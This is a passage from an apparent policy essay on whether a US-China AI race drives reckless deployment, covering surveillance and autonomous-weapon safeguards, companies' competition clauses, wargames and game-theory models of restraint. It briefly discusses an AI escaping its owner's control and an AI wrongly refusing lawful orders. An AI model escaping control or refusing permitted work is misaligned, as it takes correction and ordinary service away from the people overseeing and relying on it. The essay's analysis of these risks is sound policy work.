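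Congress did the least. Hegseth notified its committees of the designation, as the law required, but he didn't say in his letters what milder measures he had considered. EFF mainly objects that Congress had passed no rule of its own to protect people's privacy. The limits on surveillance therefore depended on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company, and on what the company would accept. If Anthropic's later management dropped the exclusion, Americans would have no more legal protection than they had before the dispute.

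### Safeguards that don't depend on a supplier

The most direct remedy is a law restricting what data the government can buy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants to stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk and analysing it for domestic surveillance and policing. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required agencies to get a court order for much of the data they now buy, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents say such a law would deny the FBI information that advertisers and foreign spies could still buy. Congress could answer this objection by restricting sales of the data to all buyers.

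Data that the government already holds would be harder to deal with. An agency barred from buying location records could still have AI search tax files, visa applications and camera footage. A stronger law would cover analysis as well as collection, for example by requiring an agency to get a judge's approval before combining databases to build a profile of someone. Inspectors would then have to check the systems' logs, because the person being profiled would not notice.

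Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, so a president who ignored a ruling could lose control of them. But an enemy might find a way to use the switch, and judges might use it wrongly in a war they don't understand, or never use it. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with a purchasing decision during a conflict, and would probably be more reluctant to switch off weapons.

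Amodei would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by police. This avoids most of the military objection, because the army could still use the weapons against foreign enemies. But the ban wouldn't physically stop the same drones from flying over an American city if the people or software controlling them didn't follow the law, so it would work best together with a switch that the president couldn't override.

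Another proposal is to require a minimum number of people to approve certain actions, so that a leader can't command an automated army almost alone. Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. If an order needs two officers, both will approve it 81% of the time. If it needs fifty, all of them will approve it only about 0.5% of the time. But if the leader picks loyal officers who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, all fifty will approve it about 60% of the time. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on who appoints the officers and who can dismiss them.

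Such a rule can also block lawful orders. If each of the fifty officers mistakenly refused 1% of lawful orders, at least one would object to about 40% of them. Letting any forty of the fifty approve an order would solve that problem but weaken the protection. If each officer had a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, it would still get forty approvals about 99% of the time. If each had a 30% chance, it would get them about 8% of the time. A large group with a lower threshold is therefore useful only if a good share of its members would refuse. The rule suits decisions that can wait, such as sending armed drones into a city, because no such group could vote on each incoming missile.

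AI could also refuse some unlawful orders. Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight instead of blindly following orders. This could restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers. The main objection is the same as the department's complaint about Anthropic. A model that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and the company that trains it may build in its own opinions.

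Elected legislators could write the rules for refusal, and the department could test each model against them. The department already tests new Claude models before approving them. Testing wouldn't prevent every mistake, particularly when an order's legality depends on facts the model doesn't have. But mistakes matter less in an office than in battle. If an AI system wrongly refuses to compile a file on a journalist, the official can take the request to a judge, which delays the work by a day.

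Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Someone singled out by an automated tax agency could then use AI to search for errors in the case, or for signs that the agency was treating critics more harshly. Somebody would have to pay for this access, and the government would resist sharing its classified systems. The proposal also wouldn't help people who don't know the government is watching them.

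Finally, agencies could write safeguards into their AI contracts, such as permanent logs, access for independent inspectors and tests for hidden loyalties. In early 2026 the administration was instead using its buying power to remove suppliers' limits. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, published a draft clause that would have required AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use and barred their systems from refusing work because of the suppliers' own policies. After contractors objected, the agency extended the comment period into April and held the clause back from the contract update it was meant for.

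The main objection to relying on procurement rules is that the executive branch writes them for itself and can change them without a vote in Congress. The public usually can't enforce a contract between an agency and its supplier. OpenAI's surveillance term protects Americans only if OpenAI learns of a breach and is willing to confront the department. Congress could put the same term into law, require agencies to report how they use AI, and let people sue when an agency breaks the rule.

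## Whether there is a race, and whether it has caused haste

Models of a race assume that rivals fear each other and predict how those rivals will act. Several writers doubt that the United States and China are in such a race. Some think there is nothing to win, some think China isn't taking part, and some think American companies have exaggerated the rivalry for their own ends. Even if they are all right, belief in a race could still lead to reckless deployment, because a government can hurry to win a race that it only imagines. But officials can also cite a race to justify something they already wanted to do, in which case the rivalry didn't cause their decision.

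### What the sceptics deny

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), dispute in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that anyone could win. The United States won the race to the Moon by landing there, but military AI has no comparable endpoint. Each side would keep adding capabilities, and each advance would soon spread to the other. To win for good, a country would have to use a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. People who believe in a decisive advantage do have something like this in mind, but most voters would understand winning a race very differently.

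Arbel and Tokson also think that speed partly defeats its own purpose, because rivals learn what the leader learns. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of copying more directly, by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice, while AI methods spread through papers, software and researchers who change jobs. The present three-month gap in public models fits this account better than it fits Anthropic's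 hopes for a long lead.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker for AI that builds better AI. They accept that such AI could in theory make a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns and think a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote in May, and the acceleration that Amodei reported in September is evidence against diminishing returns. It isn't yet evidence against rivals catching up, since Chinese models have kept up. Arbel and Tokson still see some value in a lead, and they want the government to weigh its benefits against the harms of lax regulation, as it does with medicines and cars.

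Other sceptics look at what China is doing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI plan, and finds no mention of superintelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The plan is mostly about getting AI into industry, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, does mention general AI, but only as something to "explore". The government also hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, as a state in a hurry to build AGI would probably have to. Amadori and colleagues conclude that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

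Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, accept that the United States and China are competing but think Washington has misunderstood the contest. They expect the country that uses AI most widely to come out ahead, even if its models are slightly worse. China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and DeepSeek's models are in 260 Chinese hospitals. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald think that rigorous safety testing would help democracies compete, because people who doubt that AI is safe will resist using it at work.

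The robots are poor evidence about advanced AI, since many of them do fixed jobs that don't need a frontier model. A country can also pursue wide use and the best models at once. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Xi Jinping ordered China in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Chinese labs now trail by months rather than years, but this doesn't establish what Beijing wants, because companies that copy well could get this close without a state program. There is good evidence that China has not organised a national race to superintelligence, but not that it is indifferent to who has the best models.

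### Who told the story, and to whom

Transformer traces how American companies promoted the idea of a race. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

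Companies have used the race argument for aims that have little to do with dangerous AI. OpenAI told the government that rules on copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances in the AGI race, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives first connected American values with lightly regulated AI, and that several senators then adopted the idea.

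A self-interested warning can still be true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people giving it are sincere. Some backers of the idea of a race to AGI also had no product to sell. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. A history of lobbying in Washington also can't establish what China intends.

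Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race might also start one by setting off a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't yet determined to race to superintelligence, and worry that the United States could provoke it into starting. There are small signs of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

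### What safety rules would cost

Much of the opposition to AI safety laws depends on the claim that they would make the United States lose its lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much of its lead the country would lose. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. As he describes them, the largest companies would have to publish their safety policies, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. They would have to tell the government about any model that could.

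Alexander's estimate has four steps:

- Two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself.
- He expects OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add a thousandth to the cost at most.
- People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1%.
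- He adds another 1% for measures that campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If American training runs cost 2% more, the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. The tenfold figure is a little high, since Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each country has added imply an advantage of about 7.2. But a 2% cost increase would reduce that only to about 7.1.

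Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2% loss of compute shortens the lead by three to six days. If the rules instead cause a 20% loss, ten times his estimate, they shorten it by one to two months. The actual lead is about three months, which suggests that his conversion is too high and that a 2% loss shortens the lead by only about a day.

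Delay is harder to measure this way, because a month's wait lasts a month however much the training run cost. Its effect on a country's lead depends on what work has to stop. If a company holds a finished model back from customers for 30 days while officials examine it, the company loses sales, but its engineers can still use the model and start on the next one, so the country's lead hardly changes. The lead would shrink by the full 30 days only if the company also had to stop training or using the model internally.

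Alexander's measures would slow development little, partly because they mostly produce information. As he describes them, they require a company that finds its model dangerous to report it, but not to stop. Acting on the information could slow development far more, as the much slower common pace in Gan's model suggests.

If safety measures delayed a country by only a few days, the usual race models would be wrong to assume that caution makes a leader lose ground. A country three months ahead would have no reason to skimp on something that takes six days. So either the proposed laws fall well short of full precautions, or something other than the race explains why people fight them, and probably both are true. Alexander's estimate is a strong answer to people who say that SB 53 will let China win, but it is little help in judging whether a country could slow down for long enough to make very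 powerful AI safe without falling behind.

Alexander also argues that safety rules could help the United States compete. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Safety rules might also prevent a disaster that could lead to much harsher regulation than anyone is proposing now. He worries more about laws that burden ordinary users of AI. Colorado passed one in 2024 that requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such laws slow adoption, which is where he expects China to compete hardest.

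### Two races that one side imagined

The United States has hurried before to beat a rival that wasn't close. German army officials concluded in early 1942 that they couldn't build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, and the German project shrank. The Americans didn't know this and kept racing Germany for more than two years after it had mostly dropped out.

In November 1944 an American intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project a few weeks later, because he had joined only to deter Hitler. Almost nobody followed him. By then the project employed a huge workforce, the United States was still at war with Japan, and the scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. The Soviet Union was becoming another reason to continue. The Americans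 pushed to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and the first test took place on July 16, 1945, the day before the conference opened.

The fear of Germany was reasonable in 1939, but it explains the start of the Manhattan Project better than its continuation. A crash program for AI could also continue after its original reason was gone. Even if the US government discovered that China had no plan to race to superintelligence, the companies, budgets and careers built on the race would remain.

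The missile gap of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States, never existed. President Eisenhower had photographs from spy flights that gave him good reason to doubt it, but he couldn't publish them, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the gap was disproved, partly because the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted even more.

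Fear of Soviet missiles also affected how carefully the United States built its own. To save time, the Air Force developed, manufactured and deployed Atlas, its first long-range missile, at the same time rather than in sequence. In 1963 and 1964 four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos during fuelling exercises. Atlas used dangerous liquid fuel and might have had accidents on any schedule, but overlapping the stages is the kind of corner-cutting to expect if rivalry drives reckless deployment.

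The imaginary race later became real. The Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The American buildup gave Soviet leaders a good motive, though they had others, including their humiliation over Cuba.

The same mistake is less likely with AI than with missiles, because anyone can download a Chinese model and test how good it is. Outsiders still have to guess what China is keeping private and what its leaders intend, and the Americans were wrong on these points in both earlier cases.

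### China as a reason in American policy

Since January 2025, the US government has repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. This reason is more convincing for some decisions than for others.

Six months before President Trump returned to office, the Republican platform promised, in the name of innovation and free speech, to repeal an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." R1 gave the administration a better argument for the repeal, which it had already decided on.

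Biden's officials feared China too. According to Transformer, they told reporters that they had calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead in AI. They restricted China's access to chips, yet they introduced the safety reporting that Trump removed. Fear of China therefore can't by itself explain deregulation, since both administrations faced the same rival but chose opposite policies on safety.

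In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulations that slow AI development, and gave rivalry as the reason. But it also called for deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, which has much more to do with American politics than with China. The plan included some safety work as well. SCSP's *Winning the AI Race* describes plans for new testing frameworks, exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and preparations for AI incidents.

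The administration and its allies have also tried to stop US states from regulating AI. In 2025 industry groups supported a ten-year ban on such laws, and one trade association's leader called it important in the race against China. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said at the signing, according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. According to Ferguson, the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 in which it asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to block state laws that conflict with the goal of global dominance.

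Companies dislike complying with fifty different laws, which is an argument for a single national rule that has nothing to do with China. But the framework would have removed state rules without putting a federal regulator in their place. China may have helped to sell this policy, but companies would have wanted it anyway. Not everyone was persuaded. By June 2026, when Ferguson wrote, state legislators had introduced about 370 AI bills that year, nearly a third of them in Republican-controlled chambers.

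The clearest evidence that rivalry between states encourages haste comes from the military. When Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to bring AI into a range of systems, he said military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson quote him. The official in charge thus accepted less reliable AI and gave competition as his reason. Ferguson notes that Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir, an enthusiast for this approach, wants the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release. That would leave little time to find out how a new model behaves in combat.

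This evidence is strong about intentions but weaker about results. Newspapers have connected AI with the speed of the American bombing of Iran, in which one strike hit a girls' school. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance. The reports don't establish that an AI error caused the strike on the school, or that more testing would have prevented it.

Chip policy raises doubts about how seriously the administration takes the race. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the United States would add ten times as much as China, but if it sold China advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. Alexander estimates that this change would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, while the safety laws would shorten it by less than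 a week. Yet the administration has eased some chip controls, and Sacks questioned the controls while opposing safety regulation.

Sacks answers that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, so selling chips is part of winning. That position is consistent, but it describes a contest for customers. A country competing for customers has much less reason to accept a catastrophic risk than one that expects the loser to be conquered.

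Some of the record also points toward more caution. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that provides for voluntary reviews of new AI models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats these reviews as a major change of direction. Quaggin, in *Trump’s AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*, likewise describes a shift away from a largely hands-off policy. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

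Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House in September on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement, and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

The timing of these steps fits the rivalry claim poorly. Trump scrapped the safety reporting rules when Chinese models were, on average, about seven months behind. He introduced the reviews and the September agreement when Chinese models were only three to five months behind. If fear of being overtaken were the main influence on American policy, the policy should have loosened as China got closer, but it became slightly stricter. Models such as Mythos and a series of security incidents probably explain the change, since they made the danger easier to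 see. This suggests that rivalry affects policy but that other pressures can outweigh it.

### Haste inside the companies

The best evidence of rushed testing is about a company, OpenAI, and does not involve China. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier, and that executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

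In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the pursuit of market share and investors' money. He points out that Amodei warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. If Karpf is right, a treaty with China would leave much of the pressure in place.

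Several companies have also written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

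The reasoning is sound for one company, because a careful developer gains little by withholding a dangerous capability that everyone can already get from a careless one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful can lower the standard for all. Companies may also disagree about what counts as a comparable safeguard, and each has an interest in judging its rivals harshly.

These clauses mostly concern "another developer", so an American rival could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic imagined loosening the rules in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent, after consulting the government. That earlier clause was about rivalry between states, and it set a much higher bar. The clauses are evidence that companies expect competition to weaken safety, but not that any company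 has used one.

Companies have also given up sales for the sake of caution. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 large organisations and gave them $100 million in credits to use it. OpenAI then made its competing model, GPT-5.5, available first to people defending critical computer systems. Ferguson sees Anthropic's limited release as a display of power to its rivals. It may have been good advertising, but both companies still restricted their best hacking tools when either could have taken customers from the other by releasing its model more widely.

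### What simulated races can tell

Because nobody can rerun history without a rival, some researchers study the question with games. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that racing tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain.

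Such games are useful for learning what informed people do when they believe they are in a race, but they are much weaker evidence that the race exists or that it would end badly. The designers built the game to resemble a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the players start with the belief in question. The moderator ruled that the export ban made the invasion more likely, and a moderator with a different view of China could have ruled that it had no effect. Players also don't have shareholders, voters or real armies to worry about, and they know the game will end the same day.

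RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises instead examine how officials would respond to an AI crisis. Participants play the president's senior national security advisers. They receive a scenario, discuss what it means and what their staffs suggest, and recommend a response to the president. This can reveal whether officials would notice a loss of control or mistake it for a foreign attack. But the exercise starts after the crisis has happened, so it can't show whether rivalry was the cause.

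A game could test the rivalry claim more directly if its designers varied one thing at a time. Some groups could include a Chinese team and others only American companies. If players skipped as many safety tests without the Chinese team, competition between companies would be enough to explain the haste. Other groups could face a Chinese team that the rules make cautious, without being told so, which would recreate the missile gap.

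### How to tell the two rivalries apart

The best clue to what causes haste is timing. Companies keep records of when they planned to finish testing a model and when they released it. If they cut tests short mainly when an American competitor is about to release something, the pressure is commercial. If they do so after Chinese releases, the cause could be fear of China or fear of losing customers to a cheap Chinese product. To separate those two, investigators would have to look at systems that Chinese companies can't compete to sell, such as AI for the American military. Fear of losing sales to China can't explain haste there, though competition among American contractors still could.

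Internal documents would also help. Executives know that the argument about China works on senators, so their statements to senators are weak evidence. The messages they send each other when they decide to shorten a test are much better evidence. Records like the emails behind the report on OpenAI could settle the question for a particular release, and outside evaluators or courts could obtain more of them.

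The most informative test would be a binding rule that made all American companies slow down together. No American company could then gain on another by skipping safety tests, so most of the commercial pressure between them would disappear. If the government suspended the rule as soon as a strong Chinese model appeared, the likely reason would be fear of China. If the government kept the rule, that would suggest that competition between American companies had caused most of the harm.

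## Whether informed governments would choose restraint

Better information might end a race that depends on mistaken fears. It could also make the race worse, if governments learned that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even this discovery should make governments hold back. They accept the two beliefs behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to end badly even for the winner.

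### Why the prize might not be worth winning

A race could start a war before anyone won it, since a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and they doubt all of them:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
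- The United States might keep its project secret. But rivals could probably notice the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers.
- China might expect to win. But that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The possibility of Chinese spying doesn't strengthen the case for racing to build advanced AI. If China can steal American work, the United States gains little by going faster, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

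The winner could also lose control of the AI it built, because an AI able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman think only a very rapid jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. But a rapid jump would leave engineers little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working.

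If the winner kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it could also use it to dominate their own country. Americans who want to win in order to protect democracy could therefore end up destroying it.

The risks of war and loss of control are good reasons for a government to hold back. Concentrated power is a weaker reason, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would hold it. The prospect of such power gives Congress and voters a reason to oppose a race, but an ambitious president might find it attractive.

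Supporters of an American lead can also avoid the argument by making a weaker claim. The argument applies fully to Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage. Someone who wants only a better army and some time for safety work doesn't have to believe in a sudden jump, and a modest lead would frighten China less. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

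### How much danger it takes

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose a state values shared restraint at 3, a race by both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Winning alone is worth 5, and a disaster is worth −10. If q is the chance that racing alone ends in disaster, the expected value of racing alone is 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q.

| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
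|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no risk of disaster | 5 | 1 |
| Races, with a 20% risk of disaster | 2 | 1 |

With no risk of disaster, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, racing alone is worth 2, less than the 3 from shared restraint. But a state still does better by racing if its rival races, so the game is now a trust dilemma. The game changes type at a risk (q) of about 13%, where the value of racing alone, 5 − 15q, equals 3. For simplicity, the table keeps the value of a mutual race at 1, although a mutual race could also end in disaster.

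In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. If p is the probability that the rival does, then at a 20% risk the expected value of holding back is 3p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is at least as good when p is one half or more. The confidence required falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, from 80% at a 15% risk to 29% at a 30% risk.

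This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In their example, shared restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, so holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. (Their table swaps the values for racing alone and holding back alone, apparently by mistake.) But the numbers are only illustrative, and a government that valued winning more highly would need much more reassurance.

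The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the risk of disaster in every outcome in which someone races. The level of risk at which the game changes type then depends only on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is, both measured against shared restraint. The game changes at a 10% risk if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. In the essay's example, winning is 2 points better than shared restraint and disaster is 13 points worse, so the game changes at a risk of about 13%.

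The essay also points out that fear of losing doesn't affect the point at which the game changes type, because a state tempted to break a shared pause compares the pause with winning. But it does increase how much the state needs to trust its rival. If falling behind were worth −5 instead of 0, a state facing a 20% risk would have to be 86% sure that its rival was holding back, up from 50%. When officials say that nothing else would matter if China won, they make restraint harder even if both governments agree about the danger.

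### When the rival is already racing

Katzke and Futerman describe one case in which a well-informed state would still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks its own system has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that waiting carries a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as its own system escaping. Building then looks safer than waiting.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this problem into a model. Two states could each deploy a very advanced AI at a cost of I. The AI is worth V to whichever state deploys it first, and it works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the states expect:

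- πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first
- −(1 − π)D for waiting while the rival deploys

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let π be 0.8, V be 5, I be 1 and D be 20. The state that deploys first expects to lose 1, and the state that waits expects to lose 4. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If D were 40, the upper end would rise to 11.25, because a larger prize would be needed to justify the risk, but the lower end would not move, because the incentive to go first would stay the same.

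The problem is worse if each state trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy first adds 2 to the state's expected loss from disaster, which is more than the cost of deploying. The state would therefore deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs would be worse custodians of AI can lead to this conclusion, and Chinese officials could reason the same way about American labs. Tan therefore expects that a frightening accident could speed up a race, because each side would become more anxious to keep the other from getting the technology.

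The shared danger cancels out in a similar way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Suppose coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and a country can raise its chance of coming first from 50% to 75% by rushing, which gains it 2 on average. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss from the added danger is less than 2, and they can sustain restraint if it is more than 2. But both countries bear the whole loss as soon as either rushes. A country whose rival is already rushing can't reduce the danger by being careful, so it rushes too.

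Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems, because they consider different situations. Katzke and Futerman ask whether a state would break a pause that its rival was keeping, while Tan asks what a state would do if its rival was about to deploy anyway. Both answers can be right, and if they are, governments have a much better chance of avoiding a race than of stopping one that has already begun.

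Tan's result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the earlier example, suppose the risk of disaster is 20% whether one state races or both do. A mutual race is then worth −1.2 to a state and holding back alone is worth −2, so the state joins the race. But if its joining raised the risk above about 27%, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. At 30%, for example, a mutual race would be worth −2.3. A second racer probably adds danger, since a leader with a close rival has less time for precautions, but nobody knows how much.

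### When a pause is in both sides' interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states whose own caution can reduce the danger. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. The paper calls this pause a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still finish first, so pausing is closer to slowing development than to banning it.

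The outcome depends mostly on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that the technology is possible, their formulas give these results:

- If a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma.
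- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less certain to win.

An uneven race can be harder to stop than an even one. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states take the same precautions, and a disaster would be about as bad as winning is good, the leader would pause even if its rival did not. The rival would keep racing unless a disaster were 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. A careful leader could then slow down and give a reckless rival a chance to win. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a democracy to build up a lead and use it for safety alone.

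Roussel and colleagues write that the pull toward a race is strongest when the states are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues that a close race strengthens the case for a truce, since cooperation could help both countries get the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. The formulas partly support the Lawfare argument, because a modest lead can make restraint harder to sustain than no lead. Two level states can sustain a shared pause if a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but if one state has a 79% chance of winning, the disaster must be 3.1 times as bad.

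Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first claim depends on the second, because restraint stops being rational for a state that expects its rival to race. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint requires confidence that the other side is also constrained, but thinks a pact could work without trust.

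Tan is less sure that verification would be enough. A state could be careful if inspectors found that its rival was years from deploying, but if the rival was weeks away, the state might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan would therefore also guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 20, a 44% share would remove the incentive to deploy too early. This would work for profits, but it is hard to see how a winner could share military dominance, or why the loser would believe a promise to do so.

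### Speed or sabotage

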